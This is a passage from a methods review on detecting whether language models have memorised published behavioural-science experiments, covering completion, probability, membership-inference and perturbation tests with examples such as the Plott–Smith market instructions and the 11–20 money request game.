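The closest published work to a test of experimental instructions is a test of personality and values questionnaires. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four such questionnaires. In one task, they gave a model a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the item's wording. They discarded refusals and measured how close in meaning each remaining answer was to the real item. The average similarity was 0.31, no better than the 0.32 they got by comparing each item with a short definition of the trait it measures. GPT-5 reached 0.56.

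In the gap task, Han and colleagues removed the most informative word from each item, such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved". The models restored it 39 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 restored it 79 per cent of the time. However, a model that has learned what personality questionnaires usually contain can guess some of these words. Han and colleagues had no model known to be uncontaminated, so they used the weaker models in their sample as a rough baseline. GPT-5's lead could therefore reflect better guessing as well as better memory. New items of the same type, written after the models' training cut-offs, would have helped to separate the two.

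Numbers are harder to guess. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the values of economic series on given dates. It gave some closing levels of the S&P 500 share index exactly, but only for dates before its knowledge cut-off. Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat such results as a lower bound on memorization, since a different prompt may produce a number that the first did not.

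The sellers' part of the Plott–Smith instructions contains several numbers, and they differ in how much a correct answer would show.

| Number removed | Original | Can the model get it without memory? | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | $0.30 | Hardly; the amount is arbitrary and unusual | Good |
| Price of each unit | $100 | Yes, as a round guess, or from the $200 revenue | Poor |
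| Cost of two units | $190 | Only if a later mention stays in the prompt | Fair |
| Profit | $10 | Yes, by subtraction | None |
| Cost of a second unit | $10 | Yes, by copying the profit figure just above | Poor |

Another version of the test changes the numbers in the passage. Suppose the researcher raises the price in the sellers' worked example from $100 to $120 and the cost of two units from $190 to $205, and keeps every other word. The researcher then gives the model the altered passage up to "Your total profit would then be" and lets it continue. A model that works from the prompt will write $240 − $205 = $35, while one that repeats the memorised text will write $200 − $190 = $10.

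The next sentence of the instructions provides a second check. It warns sellers that they would lose money if they sold two units for less than their total cost, which is now $205. An answer of $190 would be stronger evidence of memory than a profit of $10. A model might produce a round number like 10 by mistake, but $190 appears nowhere in the altered prompt and is not a simple sum of the new figures.

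Most current models can subtract 205 from 240, so they will probably answer $35 whether or not they have memorised the original. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about memory. Repeating the test helps somewhat, but even if a model makes no errors in 100 runs, its true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

With an open-weight model, the researcher can also measure how likely the model was to print the original number instead of the altered one. The researcher compares the probabilities of "190", the original cost, and "205", the altered one, at the point where the cost belongs, then repeats the comparison in newly written instructions with the same altered figures. If "190" had a probability of 2 per cent after the Plott–Smith wording and 0.01 per cent after the new wording, the old wording would have made the original number 200 times more likely, even though the model would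 almost always print the right one. Nobody appears to have published such a test on these instructions.

### Probability tests

The probability that a model reproduces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. For a target of n tokens t₁ to tₙ after a prompt p,

P(t₁ … tₙ | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

Small differences in per-token probability compound over a passage. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the model will reproduce the whole passage in about three attempts out of five (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). At 0.90 per token, it will do so in about one attempt in 200 (0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Unfamiliar passages usually have far lower probabilities still, because ordinary prose contains many points where several words would fit.

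The researcher can run the real passage through the model once, without sampling any output, and read off the probability of each actual token. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, an average of about 87 per cent per token. They checked this threshold on books published in 2025, after the training cut-off of the Llama models they tested. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage had a probability within ten orders of magnitude of the threshold.

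Probabilities can reveal memory that a completion test would miss. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to text from *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and from a newer book by the same author. By that comparison, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the older book, but only 12.3 per cent was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the memorised text was much more probable than the newer book's prose, but still too improbable to show up in the output.

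*LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) presents a probability test for the short questions that psychologists use. The test examines only the question, because a model can assign high probability to an answer it has worked out, but it can rarely predict the exact wording of a question it has never been trained on. When a model has memorised a question, its predictions are uncertain for the first few words and then nearly certain for the rest. LogProber scores this pattern, and Yax and colleagues treat a score below 1 as a sign of contamination.

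Researchers tested LogProber on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose best-known item is about the price of a ball that costs £1.10 together with a bat. For Llama 1 7B, the old items had an average score of −0.40, while new items with the same logic, such as one about a scarf and a hat, averaged 2.64. The researchers then trained copies of the model on the new items. When they trained a copy on the questions alone, LogProber flagged the items, but the model's accuracy did not rise. When they trained a copy to give the answers without learning to predict the questions, its accuracy rose, but LogProber detected nothing. A model can therefore memorise a question and learn its answer independently.

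Binz and colleagues used a version of LogProber on the experiments in Psych-101, running each prompt up to the first human choice, and found no evidence of contamination. This is better evidence about their prompts than about the original instructions, because they simplified some of the instructions when transcribing them. The test might therefore have missed a model's memorisation of the published wording.

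Another test compares a text with rearranged versions of itself. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) shuffled the four answer options of multiple-choice questions, which leaves the meaning unchanged. If the model gave the original order a higher probability than any of the other 23, they concluded that the question had been in its training data. They tested this on 1,000 questions, half of which they had just used to train a Llama 2 model. The method classified 71 per cent correctly after one pass through the training questions and 91 per cent after ten, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their figures imply that after one pass it also flagged about a fifth of the questions they had not used, when chance alone would give one in 24. Either some orders are more natural than others, or the model had already learned some of these questions in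 its original training.

The Plott–Smith text allows a similar comparison. One sentence says that participants with sellers' information will act only as sellers, and the next says that those with buyers' information will act only as buyers. Swapping the order of the two roles does not change the meaning. If the model assigns a much higher probability to the published order than to the swapped one, but shows no such difference on new instructions with the same structure, it has probably memorised the order.

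All these methods require the probability of text that the researcher supplies. Many closed models return no probabilities, or return them only for tokens they generated. Yax and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities by sampling the next token many times at each position, but this is expensive. For most closed models, completion and gap tests are the practical options.

### Membership inference and its critics

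Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in the training data even if the model cannot reproduce it, which is harder than testing for reproduction. One well-known method is Min-K%, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023. It averages the log probabilities of the least probable tokens in a passage, for instance the lowest 20 per cent. A passage the model has not seen should contain a few very improbable words and so score lower than one from the training data.

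Such methods have done badly on large models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested a range of them on models trained on the Pile, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In most settings, the methods barely beat random guessing. Developers train on enormous datasets and go through them only a few times, so a single document has little effect on the model. Texts inside and outside the training data are also hard to tell apart, because new documents repeat much of what older ones contain.

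Duan and colleagues also explain why earlier results looked better. The texts from the training data were older than the comparison texts, so a method could score well by detecting differences between periods. A researcher who compared the Plott–Smith instructions with instructions written in 2026 would make the same mistake. The 1978 text calls a seller "he" and refers to numbered sheets of paper being handed out, and this wording might be more or less predictable to a model for reasons unrelated to memory.

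Stronger methods exist, but they require training many reference models, some with the text and some without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues extended one to models of up to 1 billion parameters, still tiny by current standards (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). Puerto, Gubri and colleagues found that membership inference can work on language models if it pools evidence from many documents (*Scaling Up Membership Inference*, 2024). Pooling could help show whether a developer had trained a model on a whole archive of experimental instructions, but not whether the model had been trained on one particular set.

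LogProber's success is consistent with these findings. The old Cognitive Reflection Test items are all over the internet, and the fine-tuned models were trained on each new item 30 times, whereas membership inference tries to detect a document that a model may have processed only once. If the Plott–Smith text appears only a few times in a model's training data, membership inference will probably miss it.

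### Matched control passages

Any of these scores means little until the researcher knows what a similar but unmemorised text would score. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. The researcher collects N control passages that match the text in kind, length and format but were not in the training data, and scores them in exactly the same way. The p-value is

p = (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as the text) / (N + 1).

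With 19 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, when the Plott–Smith text scores higher than all of them. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 controls. The error rate holds for a single comparison, so a researcher with a dozen target passages should decide beforehand how to combine their results into one score.

Finding good controls for a text from 1978 is difficult. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues mention a similar problem with the Sherlock Holmes stories, which have no perfect match because Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another. The best controls for Plott and Smith would be instructions from the same years that a laboratory kept on file but that never appeared in print or online. Instructions posted after the model's cut-off are easier to find, but they differ in style and may borrow sentences from older ones.

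Researchers should remove quotations from other works from a control text before scoring it. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a new *Hunger Games* novel as a control, they had to remove its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model knew well. Leaving such text in raises the score that the tested passage has to beat, which can make the test miss real memorisation but does not create false alarms. Because the web holds so many near-copies, nobody can be certain that a control contains nothing the model has seen, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) treats such controls as a best effort.

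A researcher could also rewrite the Plott–Smith instructions and compare the two versions, much as Yax and colleagues did with the Cognitive Reflection Test. Rewriting keeps the content the same but often makes the prose clumsier, and a model assigns clumsy prose a lower probability whether or not it has memorised the original. To control for this, the same person could also rewrite some unpublished instructions. If rewriting lowers the probability much more for the Plott–Smith text than for the unpublished texts, memorisation is the likely reason.

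## Testing whether a model recognises an experiment and knows its result

A model that cannot continue the Plott–Smith instructions may still be able to identify the experiment they come from and describe how its prices behaved. The simplest test is direct questioning, in which the researcher shows the model a study's prompt and asks what existing study or theory it resembles, what the best move is and how the experiment ends. This method works on closed models and costs almost nothing, but a dispute in 2025 showed that the answers are harder to interpret than they seem.

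### The naming-game dispute

In May 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in *Science Advances* that groups of language models develop shared conventions without central direction. Their models played the naming game, a standard model of how a population settles on a common word. In each round, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a short list. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. An agent's prompt includes its past rounds but not the fact that it belongs to a larger group. With several versions of Llama and with Claude 3.5, one word eventually spread through the whole group.

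They also found that groups favoured certain words even when agents tested alone had no preference, an effect they call collective bias. According to *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, which summarises the experiment, a group can settle on a word that its members are unlikely to choose individually. In other runs, small minorities committed to a rival word overturned a convention the group had already established.

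Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the convergence was spontaneous. When two agents match, the simulation code removes every other word from their lists, which makes a repeat more likely whatever the model does. Their main objection was leakage. The models' training data probably include research on coordination games, so the agents may be acting as they have learned that players in such games act, which would look the same as spontaneous convergence.

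To test this, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked whether the setup resembled any model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. They questioned each model ten times, had GPT-4.1 classify the answers, and checked its classifications by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful word. Fewer models, but still many, predicted convergence. The answer they print in full, from GPT-4.1, describes a coordination game and a lasting convention but does not mention the naming game.

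In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended removing words as a standard part of the naming game. The game is meant to show how a whole group can agree on a word after different pairs have settled on different ones, and the removal rule does not determine that.

On leakage, they noted that GPT-4.1's answer about global convergence described only two players. They then asked each model five times whether it was facing a single opponent or a population, and every answer was a single opponent. A player who believes this should keep the first word that works. But if A and B match on one word, C and D match on another, and all four keep their words permanently, A and C will fail to match whenever they meet, and the group will never agree. The groups did agree, so the models were not rigidly following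 the strategy they recommended when questioned.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also chose their game with leakage in mind. The payoffs are the same for every word, so an agent cannot learn from the literature which one to pick. They contrast their game with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. In informal experiments in early 2024, they asked models about their choices in the ultimatum game, and most answered that they had relied on the existing literature.

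Finally, they argued that if a model were following a script that ends in stable agreement, committed minorities would fail to overturn a convention. In their experiments, committed minorities did overturn conventions, and some groups of Llama 3.1 70B switched conventions without any committed minority. The strength and direction of collective bias also differed between models.

### Which arguments hold

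Barrie and Törnberg showed that the models could classify the game, but not that they recalled it, because a player can work out the best move from the rules without knowing the literature. Suppose there are two words to choose from, and the partner repeats the word that has just matched with probability p. Repeating that word earns 100p − 50(1 − p) points on average, and switching earns 100(1 − p) − 50p, so repeating is better whenever p is above one half.

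Their question about convergence has another flaw. GPT-4.1 judged only whether an answer predicted a single global equilibrium, so it could count an answer about two players as a prediction about the whole group.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also overstate their case in the reply. They treat the two-player reading as a strong sign that the models were not relying on prior information, because most papers on the naming game involve large populations. But two-player coordination games are standard textbook material, which a model could have drawn on. The committed minorities are also weaker evidence than they suggest. An agent that favours whatever word has worked lately will eventually follow a persistent minority, and it could have learned that rule in training or worked it out from its own history.

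Collective bias is their best evidence. No published result indicates which of two arbitrary letters a group of Llama models should prefer, so the models could not have got this preference by recalling the literature. Barrie and Törnberg's critique therefore holds only for the experiment's finding of convergence. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), however, argues that existing safeguards do not answer the critique.

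The defence that no outcome is prescribed in advance does not apply to the Plott–Smith market, because theory predicts one price and human traders usually reach it. In this respect the market is closer to the ultimatum game than to the naming game.

### How often models recognise published designs

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits research that uses language models to simulate human groups. Its September 2026 revision tested whether six recent models could infer the purpose of each simulation from the available instructions for 576 such studies. They did so in 65.2 per cent of cases. The rate was about 95 per cent for ultimatum and related games, 91 per cent for games about shared resources, 63 per cent for coordination games and 62 per cent for markets.

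The rate was 50.8 per cent in an earlier round with older models, and the audit attributes the rise to the newer models' greater capability. But that round covered only 39 papers, so some of the difference may come from the mix of studies.

Inferring a study's purpose is much easier than naming the study. The first sentence of the Plott–Smith instructions mentions an experiment on market decisions, so any competent reader could infer the purpose. To test whether a model recognises the study, a question must ask for something not in the text, such as who wrote the study or which two trading rules it compared.

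*CogGym* (2026), a project that compares human and machine performance on published cognitive experiments, sets a stricter test. Models received anonymised materials from 175 experiments and had to give the paper's title, authors and year, along with their confidence. The similarity of the proposed title a to the real title b is

1 − d(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|),

where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other, and |a| and |b| are the titles' lengths. An exact match scores 1.

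This measure gives credit for a slightly misremembered title, but also for a wrong title that looks similar. The titles of Smith's 1962 article and Plott and Smith's 1978 article both begin with "An Experimental", so a model that named the wrong one would still get some credit. A researcher who tests a single study can avoid this by reading the answers.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

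To test whether naming an experiment changes a model's behaviour, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments with two prompts, one that named the experiment and one that presented the same task as routine work.

The clearest contrast came from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant judges the length of lines after hearing several people give the same wrong answer. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority in 120 trials when the prompt left out the experiment's name, but did so in 83.3 per cent of trials when the prompt included it. In some of these answers, the model stated the correct line and then chose the group's answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed, with or without the name.

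The name had a similar effect in an experiment on framing, where people choose differently depending on whether a problem describes gains or losses. With the name, the gap in choices between the two descriptions rose from 2 percentage points to 62, compared with about 50 in people. In a test of the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, gpt-oss-120B showed no effect with or without the name.

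Asch's experiment is so famous that gpt-oss-120B almost certainly encountered it in training, but this had no visible effect until the prompt named the experiment. Bose cannot tell whether the name triggered recall or worked as an instruction to conform. Giving the task a wrong name would help separate the two, but Bose has not yet run that test. The results also do not show whether the model recognised the unnamed version.

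*The PIMMUR Principles* reports a case in which models may have recognised a theory without being told about it. An earlier study told agents who was friends with whom and let them revise their own relationships. The groups tended towards the patterns that balance theory predicts, such as two friends sharing an enemy. All six models inferred the experiment's purpose from the original prompts. In a redesigned version, agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, and the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent. But the redesign also withheld information that agents would need to form balanced groups whether or not they knew the theory, so the fall is only suggestive evidence that recognition drove the original result.

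### Asking for the published result

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) used language models to reanalyse the data from 180 published studies. A model that remembered the published results could have seemed better at reanalysis than it was, so they tested recall separately. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 each paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked whether it knew the paper. If it did, it had to give the finding, the main test statistic, the sample size and its confidence. The prompt told it to write "unknown" rather than guess.

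Claude Opus 4.7 reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers. The researchers converted the statistics it recalled into Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages in standard deviations. None of the recalled values was within 0.05 of the published effect, or within the looser limit of 0.20.

This is good evidence that the model had not stored precise results for most of these papers, but the 14 it reported knowing are a small sample. Even if all 14 answers had included a usable number, a model that was right 19 per cent of the time would get all 14 wrong in about one in twenty such tests. Some answers probably had no usable number. A fixed guess of 0.4 would be within 0.20 of every true effect from 0.2 to 0.6, so 14 guesses would probably have produced a few hits by luck.

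The test also cannot show whether the model remembered the direction of an effect, because the prompt that asked for the direction included a claim that revealed it. For many LLM experiments the direction matters more than the size, since a model can imitate the result if it knows only that people conform or that prices converge. Holtdirk and colleagues caution that exposure to a paper could help a model choose a suitable analysis even if it cannot recall the effect size.

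A better way to separate memory from inference is to test for each in a separate conversation. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) did this for 52 tasks based on records from real laboratories, mostly in the natural sciences and engineering. With all tools switched off, Wan and Zhu asked the model in one conversation for the source of the task and what it remembered of it, and in another for the most likely answer. Claude Opus 5.5 named 9 sources and recalled none of their conclusions, but it worked out the answer to 2 tasks without any data. If they had asked only for the answer, they might have mistaken those 2 answers for memory.

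| Model | Studies or tasks | Source known | Result recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Holtdirk and colleagues) | 180 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Wan and Zhu) | 52 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Wan and Zhu) | 52 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-sol (Wan and Zhu) | 52 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-flash (Wan and Zhu) | 52 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Wan and Zhu) | 52 | 1 | 0 |

The two studies' counts of recognised sources are not directly comparable, because Holtdirk and colleagues gave the model the reference and asked whether it recognised it, whereas Wan and Zhu asked models to name the source from a description of the task. Still, in both studies the models recognised far more sources than results.

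Wan and Zhu also checked whether models did better on tasks whose source they could name. Opus 5.5 averaged 43.3 points out of 100 on the 9 tasks it named and 43.2 on the 22 it did not recognise. Fable 5.2 averaged 49.0 on the tasks it could name and 58.7 on the others. The groups are small, and the tasks with well-known sources may have been harder, so the comparison cannot rule out a modest benefit from memory.

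Neither study is a close guide to Plott and Smith. Holtdirk and colleagues used papers from a broad sample of articles published between 2009 and 2018, few of which are likely to be as widely taught as a classic market experiment. A model's failure to recall an ordinary paper is weak evidence of whether it can recall a textbook result.

### Questionnaires and their scoring rules

Unlike in most experiments, a participant who knows how a questionnaire is scored can aim for a particular result. Han and colleagues tested whether 21 models knew what each item measures and how many points each answer earns.

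The models averaged 0.94 out of 1 when matching items to traits or values. Random guessing would score about 0.2 on the Big Five Inventory, which measures five personality traits. When the models assigned points to answers, their average error was 0.44 points, compared with 1.60 for random guessing on a five-point scale. GPT-5's average error was 0.01 points.

Han and colleagues then told the models which score to aim for on each item. On a five-point scale, the models missed the target by 0.45 points on average and GPT-5 missed by 0.10, compared with 1.73 for random answers. So GPT-5 can produce almost any personality profile on request, though this does not show that it does so when nobody asks.

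The high scores do not prove contamination either. Anyone who understands the sentence "I see myself as someone who is reserved" can tell that it concerns extraversion and that agreeing with it suggests less of the trait. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for these tests, because a person who had never seen the questionnaire would also beat it easily. The wording tests are better evidence of memory, since a model cannot work out the exact wording of an item from its number.

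### Why the answers err in both directions

A language model has no access to a list of its training documents. When a researcher asks it "Do you know this paper?", it generates a likely answer, and either a yes or a no may be wrong.

Models often claim knowledge they don't have. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews research on invented references, including a study by Walters and Wilder that checked 636 references in short literature reviews. GPT-3.5 had made up 55 per cent of its references, and GPT-4 18 per cent. Many of the invented references combined real authors with nonexistent titles. Other research in the review suggests that models invent more when they have little training data on a subject. A model could similarly attribute an unfamiliar market experiment to Vernon Smith because he is the best-known name in the field. That answer would be right for the Plott–Smith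 instructions, but it would not show that the model had recognised them.

Failed questions are just as ambiguous, because a model may know a study's main finding without knowing its numbers. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 generate 100 computer science references and checked them by hand. The model learned titles and first authors first. It reproduced numerical details reliably only for papers that are cited far more often, and it hardly learned publication years at all. Records were close to word-perfect only for papers with more than about 1,200 citations. The study covered bibliographic details, but the pattern may well extend to experimental results such as effect sizes. For example, a model that cannot give the efficiency of Plott and Smith's posted-bid markets may still know that they compared two trading rules and which one favoured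 buyers.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. A prompt that forbids guessing will suppress some false claims, but also some correct memories that the model holds with low confidence. Asking "Which famous experiment is this?" encourages guessing, because it implies that the text comes from a famous experiment. Barrie and Törnberg's first question had a milder version of this problem, since it asked models to name an existing theory. An open request to describe the text, in a separate conversation, would show what the model produces without such a hint.

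A model's explanation of its own choices needs the same caution. When models answered that they had relied on the literature in the ultimatum game, their answers showed that they could connect the game with published research, but not that this knowledge had determined their offers. To establish that, a researcher has to change something and see whether the offers change.

### A control with invented studies

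Direct questions need a control just as the verbatim tests do. The natural one is a set of studies that do not exist.

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) used this control with American court cases. Several models had done well when asked whether real cases existed, but a model that always answered yes would also have done well. The researchers therefore repeated the question with invented cases, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, with plausible names and properly formatted citations. GPT-3.5 wrongly confirmed 66 per cent of the invented Supreme Court cases and 97 per cent of the invented district court cases. GPT-4 confirmed 0 and 7 per cent respectively. Llama 2 confirmed none, but a model that always answered no would get the same result, so a test needs both real and invented items.

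A researcher could mix twenty real market studies with twenty invented ones and ask the model whether it recognises each. Suppose it answers yes for 18 of the real studies and 12 of the invented ones. A yes is then only 1.5 times as likely for a real study as for an invented one (0.90 / 0.60), so a yes for Plott and Smith would be weak evidence that the model recognises the study. If the model answered yes for the same 18 real studies but only one invented study, the ratio would be 18 (0.90 / 0.05), and a yes would be much stronger evidence.

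To be convincing, the invented studies should match the real ones in period, subject and style of title. Some should carry the names of real experimental economists, since models often attach real names to titles that do not exist. The researcher should also search for each title beforehand, because a plausible title may belong to a real paper.

The same approach can test outcome recall. For each real study, the researcher invents a counterpart with the same design but a different title and authors, then asks the model for each study's result in a separate conversation. If the model comes within 0.20 of the published effect for 8 of the 20 real studies and 7 of their counterparts, it is probably inferring the results from the designs. If it does so for 15 real studies and 7 counterparts, the real titles and authors are probably helping it recall something.

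The questions about Plott and Smith should cover details that a model could not find in the instructions or infer from economic theory, such as the number of traders in each session or the average efficiency under each trading rule.

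## Changing the experiment to see whether behaviour changes with it

A model that recognises an experiment may still base its choices on the payoffs in the prompt. Researchers check this with perturbation tests, in which they alter the wording, numbers or structure of a known task and see whether the answers change as they should.

How a model's answers should change depends on what the researcher alters. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, divide a prompt into features that affect the payoffs and features that do not. In an ultimatum game, the sum at stake and the consequences of rejection affect the payoffs, but calling the proposer "Employee 47" instead of "Player A" does not. A model that bases its decision on the payoffs should ignore the name and respond to the stakes. A model that relies on a stored answer may fail to retrieve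 it when the wording changes, or repeat it even when the payoffs change.

The most informative tests make two kinds of change to the same task, one that should alter the answer and one that should not. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) did this with school mathematics problems that a model had already solved without writing out any reasoning. One version changed a single number, and the other paraphrased the problem.

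### What each change can rule out

The table lists five changes, from the weakest test of memory to the strongest.

| Change | What sensible behaviour on the variant rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Dependence on the exact published text | Recall of the design, the numbers or the result |
| Translation | Dependence on text in the original language | The same, since models can use in one language what they learned in another |
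| New numbers | Repetition of a published figure | Recall of the result's direction, or of a theory that predicts it |
| New story | Dependence on the published setting | Recognition of the underlying game |
| New rules that reverse the expected result | Repetition of the published result | Knowledge of a theory that also covers the new rules |

A model can still recognise the old numbers in a new story, so researchers often combine changes. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* made changes in steps for five classic games. One version had a new story and new action labels but the same payoffs, and another changed the story, the labels and the numbers. The last version used payoffs that made the published result unprofitable.

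### The snow-shovel variations

Some experiments have no payoffs to change, because they ask only for an opinion. In a 1986 study of fairness, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues described a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82 per cent of respondents in Toronto and Vancouver called this unfair or very unfair.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) gave GPT-4 the question and tested for memorisation in a February 2026 revision of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. Each prompt gave the model one of six political identities, from socialist to libertarian, and one of four new prices: $16, $20, $40 or $100. They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations. Left-wing agents judged the price rises more harshly than right-wing agents did, and larger rises generally got worse ratings.

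Horton and colleagues saw two ways in which memory could have produced this pattern. GPT-4 might have memorised the original study, or it might have learned from other texts how political labels go with views on markets. They ran three more sets of prompts:

- **Translations.** They put the original question into ten languages, including French, Greek, Japanese and Arabic.
- **Alternative stories.** GPT-4 wrote ten versions with a different product, place or event, such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday.
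- **Adversarial versions.** GPT-4 wrote ten more stories, under instructions to make them diverse and to get people to answer differently from before.

They collected ten answers to each version for every combination of politics and price, so each set also had 2,400 observations. They scored the answers from 1 for "very unfair" to 4 for "completely fair" and estimated how far each political group's scores differed from those of moderates, allowing for the size of the price rise.

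The political pattern was stable across the stories. The alternative and adversarial versions gave very similar results, and in both, left-wing agents rated the price rises as no fairer than right-wing agents did. Price also had a similar effect throughout. Each extra dollar lowered the rating by 0.004 to 0.009 points, so a rise to $100 scored roughly 0.3 to 0.8 points lower than a rise to $16.

The translations changed the results more. The baseline rating for moderates was 2.35, the lowest of the four sets (the highest was 2.86). Liberal agents rated the rises as fairer than moderates did, and conservatives hardly differed from moderates. Socialists still scored 0.60 points below moderates. Horton and colleagues suggest that "liberal" and "conservative" may mean different things outside the English-speaking world.

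These results make it unlikely that the political pattern depends on the snow-shovel text. They are much weaker evidence against the second kind of memory, because a model that had learned what socialists and libertarians usually think of price rises would show the same pattern for bread.

The adversarial set is also a weaker test than its name suggests. GPT-4 wrote the stories, and they may have failed to overturn the pattern only because it was poor at inventing counterexamples. Horton and colleagues report no human ratings of the new stories, so we don't know whether people would have changed their answers where the model did not.

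### The 11–20 money request game

Researchers can also choose a game that the model is less likely to have memorised. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the 11–20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

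Asking for 20 guarantees 20. If the other player asks for 20 with probability p, asking for 19 earns 19 + 20p on average, which is more than 20 if p is above 0.05. A player who expects the other to ask for 19 should ask for 18, and so on down. Economists treat each step down from 20 as one more level of strategic reasoning. The most common human choice was 17, three steps down.

Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game because it is newer and less famous than the beauty contest, a guessing game that economists also use to measure levels of reasoning. It is also so simple that failure would raise doubts about how models behave in more complicated settings. To check whether models remembered it less well, they asked eight models to write out the instructions of both games, 100 times per model. The models reproduced the beauty contest's instructions in 75 to 100 per cent of attempts. The highest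 rate for the 11–20 game was 2.9 per cent, by Claude 3 Sonnet.

They then had each model play the 11–20 game in 1,000 separate sessions in early 2024. Every model's distribution of choices differed significantly from that of the 108 people in the original experiment. The more advanced models mostly chose 19 or 20, two or three steps short of the typical human choice. In contrast, earlier studies had found that models matched or exceeded human reasoning in the beauty contest.

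Gao and colleagues also tried two variants from the original study. In one, a player who asks for 20 can win the bonus if the other asks for 11, and people chose 19 more often than in the basic game. In the other, every request from 11 to 19 has the same fixed cost, so going lower is no riskier, and people's choices hardly changed. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus made the same choices in both variants as in the basic game. This matched human behaviour when the cost was fixed but not when the bonus rule changed, so testing only the fixed-cost variant would have made the models seem more like people than they were.

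The contrast with the beauty contest suggests that memory may explain some earlier successes, but it cannot show this on its own, because the two games differ in more than how well known they are and some models misread the rules of the 11–20 game. Both Claude models, for example, sometimes explained their choice as if the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more.

A model can also behave differently from people in a study it has almost certainly encountered. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model a well-known set of dictator games from 2002, in which one player decides how to divide money between two players. Without an assigned identity, the models chose quite differently from the original participants. Llama was more selfish, and the other three tended to choose the largest total payout. A mismatch with human results is therefore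 poor evidence that a model has not been exposed to a study.

Gao and colleagues provided stronger causal evidence by deliberately exposing models to the 11–20 study. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made choices closer to the human ones when given access to the original paper. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on the original participants' choices and reasons, its distribution of choices was no longer statistically distinguishable from theirs. Exposure can therefore make a model's choices look human in this game, at least when the exposure is recent and concentrated.

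A model that closely matches human choices in the original game may stop matching them when the numbers change. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) searched for instructions that would make GPT-4o reproduce human choices in the 11–20 game. A mixture of prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning worked well. Some prompts not based on theory, such as orders to pick particular numbers, could also match the human choices in a single version of the game.

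Manning and Horton then changed the range to 1–10 or 1–7 and recruited new participants. The strategic prompts produced 53 to 73 per cent less prediction error than GPT-4o without instructions. The other prompts often did no better than the uninstructed model, or did worse. An instruction to pick 17 is much like a memorised answer because it fits the original game but is useless when the highest permitted request is 10.

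To compare requests across ranges, *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) rescales a request x as (x − L)/(U − L), where L and U are the lowest and highest permitted requests. On this scale, 17 in the original game and 7 in the 1–10 game both become 2/3.

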